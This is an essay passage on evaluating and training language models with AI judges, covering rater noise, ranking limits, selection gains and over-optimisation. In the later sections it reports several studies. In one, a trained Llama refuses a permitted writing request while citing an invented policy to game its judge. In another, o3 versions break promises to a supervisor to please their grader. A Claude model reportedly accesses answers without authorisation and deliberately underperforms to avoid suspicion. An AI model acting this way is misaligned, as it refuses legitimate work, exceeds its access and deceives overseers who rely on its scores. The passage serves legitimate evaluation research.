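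The researchers conclude that models are worse at evaluating such answers, which may be true, but the correlation would fall even if the models' accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and both typically vary by one point. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If quality varies by only half a point and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. Disagreement between people has a similar effect because it makes their average rating less precise. The average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 0.2 points if individual ratings typically vary by one point, and 0.3 points if they vary by 1.5.

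### When people disagree for good reasons

More raters can reduce random errors, but they can't remove differences in taste. Suppose half the guests at a retirement party like jokes and half prefer sincerity. A funny speech might have a quantile score of 0.9 for the first half and 0.2 for the second. The average of 0.55 matches neither group's opinion, and asking more guests won't change that. Before testing a model, researchers have to decide whose preferences the quality function represents.

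One person can also find two ratings equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forcing raters to choose in such cases can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. Suppose raters say whether each of 100 answers is helpful. For 40 of the answers, "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, and raters who have to choose say "yes". Judge A also says "yes" to these 40 but gets ten of the other 60 wrong. Judge B says "no" to the 40 and gets the other 60 right. Judge A agrees with the raters on 90 answers and judge B on only 60, although all of judge B's ratings are reasonable.

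The researchers recommend letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, they had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge they selected with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguity.

### How rater errors hide a judge's accuracy

Even when one answer really is better, people sometimes pick the other one. Suppose a rater picks the better answer in a share r of close pairs and a judge does so in a share a. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

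apparent accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

If the rater is right 70% of the time, a perfect judge appears to be only 70% accurate. A judge that is right 80% of the time appears to be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% accurate. The table shows how much it helps to use the majority opinion of several such raters.

| Raters per pair | Majority is right | A perfect judge appears | A judge that is right 80% of the time appears |
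|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 84% | 84% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 98% | 79% |

With one rater, a real difference of 20 percentage points between two judges appears as a difference of eight points. Detecting the smaller difference takes about six times as many comparisons.

If researchers know how accurate the raters are, they can calculate a judge's real accuracy from its apparent accuracy. They can estimate the raters' accuracy from how often two raters agree. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. But the result is sensitive to this estimate. A judge that appears to be 62% accurate is really 80% accurate if the raters are right 70% of the time, but 74% accurate if they are right 75% of the time.

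The calculation also fails if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. For example, both may prefer the longer answer when the shorter one is better. A judge that copied every mistake of a 70% accurate rater would appear 100% accurate, so high agreement with noisy raters can be a sign of shared bias.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compared how two people and a judge labelled whether models had held their position or given in under pressure. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.395 between the two people, and between 0.405 and 0.469 between a person and the judge. Because the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, their labels are of little use for detecting its mistakes, and could not show if it were more accurate than they were. The comparison also covered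 only 30 items.

### When a model grades the grader

Since human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, researchers often use another model's ratings as the reference. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 pieces of software used to test LLM judges, and a model calibrated on those scores rated the other 39. The paper acknowledges that the judges' results therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

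Testing an evaluator against a reference model is circular because any error the two share counts as a correct judgment. Training can create shared errors, and may have done so when Manvi and colleagues trained their Llama model on ArmoRM's labels.

A judge's explanations don't show whether its verdicts are right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges often gave reasons that supported their own verdicts even when people preferred the other answer. A majority vote among the best five judges was also no more accurate than the best single judge.

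A judge model that is weaker than the models it grades can even reverse their ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as mistakes and wrong answers as correct. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

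Real models don't overlap so neatly, but the researchers also found many ranking errors when Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the MMLU exam questions correctly, graded ten stronger models. They calculate that without further assumptions, a judge that agrees with the true grades 85% of the time is only guaranteed to rank two models correctly if their true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points.

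### When a judge's scores reveal the true ranking

Researchers can sometimes recover the right ranking from an imperfect judge's scores without any human labels. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is possible for a ranking of models. With two possible grades, such as right and wrong, one judge is enough if it makes mistakes at the same rate for every model and is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one.

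Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model whose answers are good 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 66%, and one whose answers are good 40% of the time gets 54%. Neither pass rate matches the true share of good answers, but the better model still ranks higher. This would be true for any other error rates that met the conditions, so ranking the models doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates.

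With three or more grades, even an unlimited number of scores may not be enough. The table gives example grades, from 1 to 3, for 100 answers from each of two models.

| | Model A: 1s, 2s and 3s | Model A: average | Model B: 1s, 2s and 3s | Model B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's grades | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 | 40, 15, 45 | 2.05 |
| True grades if the judge is always right | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 | 40, 15, 45 | 2.05 |
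| True grades if the judge gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2 | 0, 80, 20 | 2.20 | 35, 20, 45 | 2.10 |

A judge's grades can imply that model B is better than model A if the judge is always right, but that A is better if the judge grades middling answers too low. Researchers then can't tell from the grades alone which model is better. When the models' grades differ a lot, any plausible pattern of mistakes may lead to the same ranking. Otherwise, researchers need some human grades or other evidence about the judge's mistakes.

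A judge that favors its own answers violates the condition that it makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. Vossler and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible grades, the ranking can still be recovered if at least two judges meet this condition for all models except themselves and there are at least four models to rank.

These results concern the average quality of a model's answers, where mistakes on individual answers even out. They don't help much with ranking 16 answers from one model to the same prompt. If the judge gives a good speech a low grade every time, we can't detect the mistake from its other grades.

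### Correcting a judge with human ratings

Another approach is to have people grade a small sample of the answers and use their grades to correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 that people also graded, the judge passes 82% and people pass 72%. The judge is too lenient by about ten percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is about 70%.

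Dorner and colleagues show that this saves less human work than one might hope. If the judge is no better at grading answers than the model is at giving them, even the best unbiased correction saves at most half of the human labels. The amount depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones:

effective number of human labels = actual number / (1 − ρ²), at most

For such a judge, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so using it makes 200 human labels at most as useful as 400. In experiments with exam questions and conversations, the benefit stayed below this limit except when strong judges graded much weaker models. The limit doesn't apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as solving a Sudoku.

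Other corrections estimate a judge's errors and biases in more detail. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing answers into the estimate. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, treat each score as the sum of several effects. In simplified form:

score = average + strictness of the grader + quality of the model + self-preference + difficulty of the question

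The statistical models estimate all the effects together, with a range of uncertainty for each. They can also include a term for answer length. For grades from 1 to 10, they treat the sum of the effects as a position on a continuous scale and estimate where each grade begins and ends, since the step from 3 to 4 may be larger than the one from 7 to 8.

The method can show why graders disagree. In an example with simulated data, a standard measure of agreement between people and judges was below zero. The model showed that the judges were consistently stricter, and agreement was much higher after the researchers removed this difference. The standard measure can't distinguish this uniform strictness from random scoring, even though uniform strictness doesn't affect rankings.

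The method still relies on human scores to identify biased graders. If people and judges all overrate long answers, the estimated effect of length will look like a real difference in quality.

### What a full test would cost

Comparing every pair of a model's answers takes many human ratings. With 16 answers to a prompt, there are 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, so 200 prompts produce 24,000 pairs. If three people judge each pair, that is 72,000 ratings.

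Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour on average, and each comparison took about 12 minutes. At that rate, 72,000 ratings would take 14,400 hours and cost $360,000. Their annotators judged each pair on five criteria and wrote a reason for every choice, so asking only which of two short speeches they preferred would cost less. Comparing two research reports could cost far more. Using 25 raters per pair, as *Artificial Hivemind* did, would raise the total to 600,000 ratings.

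There are ways to rank 16 answers with fewer ratings. A standard sorting procedure needs at most 49 comparisons, because it doesn't compare A with C if A beat B and B beat C. That reduces the total to at most 29,400 ratings, but one wrong comparison can put several answers in the wrong place. Rating each answer separately takes only 9,600 ratings, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that separate ratings may miss subtle differences between answers.

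The ratings also go out of date. If developers retrain the model, a speech that used to be in the top tenth of its answers may become typical. Researchers can still use people's preferences between the old speeches to test whether the new model recognises quality, but not whether it knows how its answer compares with the others it would write now. Training a model to evaluate its own answers can cause the same problem, because the training may also change the answers.

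Researchers cannot always repeat the ratings. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts rate models' answers about business decisions, warns that testing newer models gets harder as the researchers lose access to those experts. New experts would also give somewhat different ratings, so a change in the results might come from the raters rather than the model.

### A more practical design

Researchers need far fewer ratings if they test only one answer per prompt. They keep the model version and settings fixed, draw 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, and pick one of the 16 at random. The model sees only this answer and estimates what share of its other answers would be no better. Raters then compare the chosen answer with each of the other 15, which takes 9,000 ratings with three raters per pair. Because the answer is picked at random, recognising that a prompt is hard doesn't help the model estimate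 how the answer ranks.

Raters should be able to call two answers equally good, and the researchers should count such ties as half. The researchers could also collect 22 more ratings for each of 200 randomly chosen pairs, to measure how often three raters misjudge a pair and how often people are evenly split. This would bring the total to 13,400 ratings, which would cost $67,000 at the rate Mikhailov and colleagues paid.

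Researchers need to know how accurate the raters are to correct the quantile scores. If all the pairs are close and the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, an answer that is better than 90% of the others will appear to be better than only about 73%. Without a correction, a model that correctly estimated 90% would seem overconfident.

A test that records only a whole-number score from 1 to 9 could also miss some of the model's ability to tell answers apart. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for two answers tied, Wang and colleagues could still identify the better one with 72% accuracy by averaging each answer's possible scores, weighted by probability.

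After the first estimate, the model sees the other 15 answers in random order and ranks all 16. If it now ranks the chosen answer much more accurately, it had probably misjudged what else it might write. If it still ranks the answer badly, it probably can't tell which answers are better. A model from another developer can do both tasks as a comparison. If the other model does equally well, the first model's success doesn't require special knowledge of itself.

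The comparison should also include simple rules, such as choosing the longest answer or the one the model was most likely to give. An evaluator that does no better than choosing the longest answer has not shown that it recognises quality. Ten of the 12 judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer answers more often than people did.

Some of the prompts should ask for computer programs, which the researchers can grade by the share of tests they pass. If a model ranks its programs accurately but not its speeches, the raters' errors may be part of the reason. With 200 prompts, the correlation between estimated and actual quantile scores would have a typical error of about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a moderate skill but too large to tell two similar models apart.

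Even this test would usually miss rare, much better answers. If one answer in 100 is much better than the rest, there is an 86% chance that none of the 15 comparison answers is that good. The test would also miss good answers that the model never gives, and it could not detect flaws that all the raters overlook. For example, raters can say which of two research plans looks more promising, but finding out which one works may take years.

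## What could be done with an evaluator that works across tasks?

If an evaluator could reliably rank answers on open-ended tasks, people could use it to pick the best of many answers, and developers could use its scores to train models to give better answers. Both methods already work well on many verifiable tasks, where a program can do the scoring.

### How much selection can gain

For very little money, a model can suggest a thousand ways to reduce a city's traffic. Most will be unoriginal, impractical or too small to matter, but a few may be good. Those few are useful only if someone can tell which they are, so the bottleneck may be judging ideas rather than producing them.

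Suppose that the quality of a model's answers and the evaluator's scores are jointly normal, with a correlation of r. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, r standard deviations above average in quality. If we draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score, the average gain over a random answer is:

gain = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws)

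The table gives this gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Number of answers | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 | 3.24 |

An evaluator with r = 0.9 gains more from 16 answers than one with r = 0.3 gains from 1,000. The weaker evaluator would need about ten million answers to gain as much.

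The correlation has to hold among answers to the same prompt. For GPT-5 in Landesberg's test, that correlation would give a gain of 0.48 from 16 answers. Using its higher correlation across all prompts would overstate the gain as 0.83.

The gain also depends on how much the answers differ. The ten retirement speeches had a standard deviation of 15 marks, so a gain of 1.59 standard deviations is about 24 marks. If a model's speeches had a standard deviation of only two marks, the same evaluator would produce a gain of about three marks.

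Judgment matters even more when a program builds on its earlier choices. Suppose it writes three variations of an idea, keeps the one that scores highest, writes three variations of that, and so on for ten rounds. Changing a good idea often makes it worse, so suppose the variations are on average half a standard deviation worse than the idea they came from. Picking the highest-scoring of three gains an average of 0.85 × r standard deviations, so quality tends to rise only if r is above 0.59. After ten rounds, the idea is on average 2.6 standard deviations better if r = 0.9, and 2.5 worse if r = 0.3.

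### Why accuracy can fall among the highest scores

Choosing among the best answers is harder than choosing among all of them. If r is 0.6 overall, it is about 0.29 among the answers that score in the top tenth, because their scores are closer together but the evaluator's errors are just as large. The formula accounts for this, but real evaluators may do worse than it predicts.

*Chasing the Tail* (2026) argues that the main weakness of reward models is that they can't reliably tell excellent answers from merely great ones. Excellent answers are rare in a model's output, so a reward model that learns from this output is trained on few of them.

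Some answers also score highly because they happen to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose r is 0.9, but one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that always earns the top score, and these answers are only of average quality. With 16 answers, the phrase rarely appears and the average gain is 1.56. The gain rises to 2.04 with 100 answers but falls to 1.07 with 1,000, because there is then a 63% chance that at least one answer contains the phrase. With 10,000 answers, the evaluator almost always picks one that contains the phrase, and the gain is close to zero.

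This is a simple case of over-optimisation, which means raising an imperfect score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. Training can raise the score much further than selection can, because a model that gets a high reward for a phrase will use it more often.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that how easily developers can train AI to do a task depends on how easily they can check the result. He calls this verifier's law, and lists five properties that make a task suitable:

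- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality.
- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

One example with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing solutions, measuring them and building on the best. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Checking every claim in an essay can also take longer than writing the essay.

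Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests does for a program. An evaluator that worked across tasks would do something similar for essays and plans, since it could quickly score and rank many of them. But it could not make people agree on what a good retirement speech is, and its scores would help only if they closely matched quality.

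As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so we can learn little from the popular ones about progress on other tasks. The law is a useful rule of thumb, but nobody has measured whether the relationship is proportional.

### Training with a language model as the judge

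In 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had developed a "universal verifier", a language model that uses various sources to check and grade another model's answers, but gave few technical details. The journalists Palazzolo and Woo wrote in *Inside OpenAI’s Rocky Path to GPT-5* that researchers hoped advances in reinforcement learning would help overcome slowing progress.

Published experiments provide better evidence. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a judge and then used its scores to train another model, Qwen3-1.7B. To make the judge's training data, they had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems, and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, label each solution right or wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to reason about a solution and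 predict its label.

In the second stage, Qwen3-1.7B trained on 3,000 problems with answers that a simple program can't check, such as complicated formulas. The judge scored its solutions without seeing the correct answers. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy after training with different judges.

| Judge | Five mathematics competitions | Physics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
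| A conventional reward model for mathematics | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, without judge training | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, after judge training | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The conventional reward model in the table was the best of three on mathematics. It may have helped so little because it gives a score without reasoning first. The physics result is encouraging because all the training problems were mathematical. It shows that the trained model's skill carried over to physics, but not that the judge can grade physics, since the judge didn't have to grade any.

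Training the judge helped only when it learned from solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. The final accuracy was 41.1% when it learned from solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and 40.4% when they came from a larger Qwen3 model, both slightly below the 41.9% achieved without this training. A judge that has trouble when a different model writes the solutions may have even more trouble when the subject also changes.

Small differences between judges can have large effects. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three judges, which were programs that compared its answers with the correct ones. They also tested the judges on 168 disputed cases that people had labelled.

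| Program that checked the answers | Agreement with people on disputed cases | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 13.3% |
| A small model trained to compare answers | 82.7% | 9.5% |
| A set of fixed rules | 6.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 31.8% |

Training with the small model made Qwen worse, although this checker agreed with people in most of the disputed cases. Training with the fixed rules worked better, even though they were right in only 6% of those cases. That figure greatly understates the rules' general accuracy, because the researchers picked cases where the rules disagreed with a strong model. Even so, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to the results of training a model against it.

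### When scores rise and quality falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked over-optimisation during training. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini judging each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Using Claude throughout would have cost about 20 times as much.

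With Qwen3-8B on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Strictness or leniency alone can't explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose, because it would only shift a judge's scores by a constant amount.

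Rubrics often repeat general criteria, such as "well-organized". If opening with a bulleted summary satisfies this criterion, a model can learn to do so in every answer, whatever the content. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison remains fair.

Rubric dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half of the criteria left out, Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 was two percentage points higher on medical questions and seven points higher on scientific ones. The score on scientific questions still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than running all 600 steps with dropout, but developers need a more reliable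 judge to tell when the peak occurs.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the habit goes unrewarded only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved Claude's scores further.

A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between judges wrongly accepting that an answer meets a criterion and the criteria themselves being flawed. When the criteria are flawed, even strong judges that follow the rubric prefer answers that judges without it consider worse overall.

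### Fooling a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, used its scores to train smaller judges, and used those judges to train other models. GPT-OSS-120B then scored those models' outputs.

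When the judges gave scores without reasoning, every model ended up over-optimised. Most eventually received the highest possible score from the judge they trained with, while GPT-OSS-120B rated them lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

Training models with judges that had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning seemed to solve the problem until the researchers read the models' answers. The models had earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B too, with rapid gains after 700 to 1,000 steps.

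In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The trained Llama 3.1 8B refused, claimed that a platform policy forbade such writing, and marked the end of its response. It then added a note saying that the refusal was correct, followed by an invented policy against such requests. Llama did the same in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. GPT-OSS-120B still gave these answers high scores after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against them.

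The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a pairwise judge scored 90.8%.

Before using each small judge for training, the researchers also measured how closely it agreed with GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

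| Small judge | Agreement | Result of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.878 | GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell |
| 4 billion parameters, learned to reason on its own | 0.851 | GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell |
| 4 billion parameters, imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 0.859 | GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to deceptive answers |

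Agreement before training did not predict the result, just as it did not for the programs that Aggarwal and colleagues tested. Higher scores from a second, stronger judge are also not enough to show that quality has improved. This applies to Yang and colleagues' results, which rely on Claude's scores, and to Aggarwal and colleagues' results on ordinary chat, which rely on other models' judgments. Aggarwal and colleagues' mathematics results are more reliable because the researchers checked them against correct answers.

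### Can a model keep improving on its own judgments?

One objection to training a model on its own judgments is that they contain no new information about the world. The model only learns to give the answers it already rates highly, and this kind of training often stops helping after two or three rounds. As the answers become more alike, the better ones also become harder for the model to identify.

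The selection formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a model draws 16 answers per prompt, keeps the one that an evaluator with r = 0.9 scores highest, and learns to produce answers like those it kept. The first round improves the average answer by 1.59 standard deviations. The new answers vary less in quality, so if the evaluator's errors stay the same size, the second round adds only about 0.9 of the original standard deviations and the third about 0.6.

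The usual reply is that a model can know more than its first answer shows. If it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, training can make its usual answers as good as its best ones. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, improved from 35.2% to 38.8% in mathematics using only its own judgments. This kind of improvement has a limit, but the limit may be high.

However, Aggarwal and colleagues could not improve Qwen3-1.7B's judgment further by training it on its own solutions. Using it as a judge after this training brought its accuracy to 37.8%, slightly lower than before. They conclude that a judge needs to be clearly more capable than the model it trains.

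New information can also come from outside the model. If a program fails a test or an experiment gives an unexpected result, that can correct a judgment the model would otherwise have repeated. AlphaEvolve can keep improving its solutions because it measures each one. An evaluator for open-ended tasks would probably need occasional results of this kind, or ratings from people, to correct its mistakes.

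### Does one evaluator suit every field?

The qualities of a good proof have little in common with those of a good retirement speech. People who are good at judging one may be bad at judging the other, and the same could be true of models.

One reply is that a general evaluator could work out what matters for each request instead of applying a single standard, much as an editor judges a recipe and an obituary differently. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that a judge that reasons does this implicitly, without a written rubric.

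Some evidence suggests that one judge can cover many fields when it is given a correct answer to compare against. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with 7 billion parameters to train a model of the same size on questions from many subjects. The trained model beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times larger, by 8.6 percentage points. The training also helped on seven benchmarks outside the training data.

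Recognising that two answers mean the same thing is a similar task in chemistry and in law. Deciding which of two essays is better differs more between subjects, and a reference answer helps much less. Su and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence that an evaluator can check answers across subjects than that it can judge quality across them.

### Learning to please the grader

A model trained against an evaluator may learn to seek high scores from it instead of doing what people want. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks high scores and one that tries to do the task well behave identically whenever the evaluator rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies this problem.

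The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then does what the grader in its documents prefers, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader prefers.

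They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
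| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader over users and developers on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, later versions behaved much like earlier ones.

In a separate test, GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. The behaviour of a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

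Adding more varied tasks to training may not fix this. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will favor earns high rewards on the new tasks too, so training on them doesn't discourage the tendency. Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, though their evidence on how it changes during training comes from a single run.

Cheating is especially easy if a model's reward is the score it gives itself, because it can rate every answer highly. In their work on forecasting a judge's scores, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by rewarding accurate forecasts rather than high ones. But a model could still learn to write answers whose scores are easy to predict, or to tailor its answers to the judge.

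Developers can partly remedy this by keeping the judges they use for testing separate from those they use for training, and by having people read a sample of the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies. They can also repeat Højmark and colleagues' test during training to see whether a model is becoming more sensitive to what its grader rewards.

### Overseeing work that people cannot check

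A reliable evaluator could help people supervise models that produce more work than anyone can read. Suppose models make 10,000 changes to a company's software, and ten of them contain a serious flaw. An evaluator that flags 90% of the flawed changes and 2% of the sound ones would flag about 209 changes, including nine of the ten flawed ones. People could examine those 209 carefully instead of skimming all 10,000.

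This would work much less well if developers had also used the evaluator to train the models. The models would have learned to avoid the flaws it detects, and possibly to make others harder for it to detect. The remaining flaws would mostly be ones it misses, so it could no longer realistically flag 90% of them.

An evaluator that compares a model's answer with others the model could have given might also reveal when the model is deliberately underperforming. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. Comparing that solution with others by the same model could expose the underperformance, but only if the model had tried its best on some of them. If it underperformed every time, each solution would look normal for that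 model, and the evaluator would need an independent estimate of what the model can do.

A model could also do well on safety tests only because it seeks its grader's approval. High scores would then not show how it behaves when it believes nobody is grading it or when the grader can't recognise bad work, which is when people would most want to rely on an evaluator.

### Faster AI research

An evaluator that made AI safer to use could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think this matters for forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research and improve itself faster and faster. Most tests of whether AI can do such research use tasks with easily checked results, but choosing a research question or recognising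 a dead end is open-ended. They cite the research agents whose papers expert reviewers rejected, and plan to repeat such tests with newer models.

A good general evaluator would narrow this gap. Agents could generate many research plans, drop the weak ones early and notice when a project was failing, instead of adding caveats as the agents in that study did. Its judgments could also be used to train better AI researchers. If the gap is one of the main things slowing automated research, closing it would leave people less time to find and fix problems with the resulting models.

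An evaluator can probably be useful for research at a lower accuracy than oversight requires. If an evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the true value of experiments, picking the one it rates highest out of 16 gains about 1.2 standard deviations over picking at random. A bad pick usually wastes one experiment, and the result shows that the pick was bad. When an evaluator approves harmful work, the mistake may do far more harm, and later results may not reveal it. An evaluator could therefore speed up AI research before it is accurate enough to rely on for safety.
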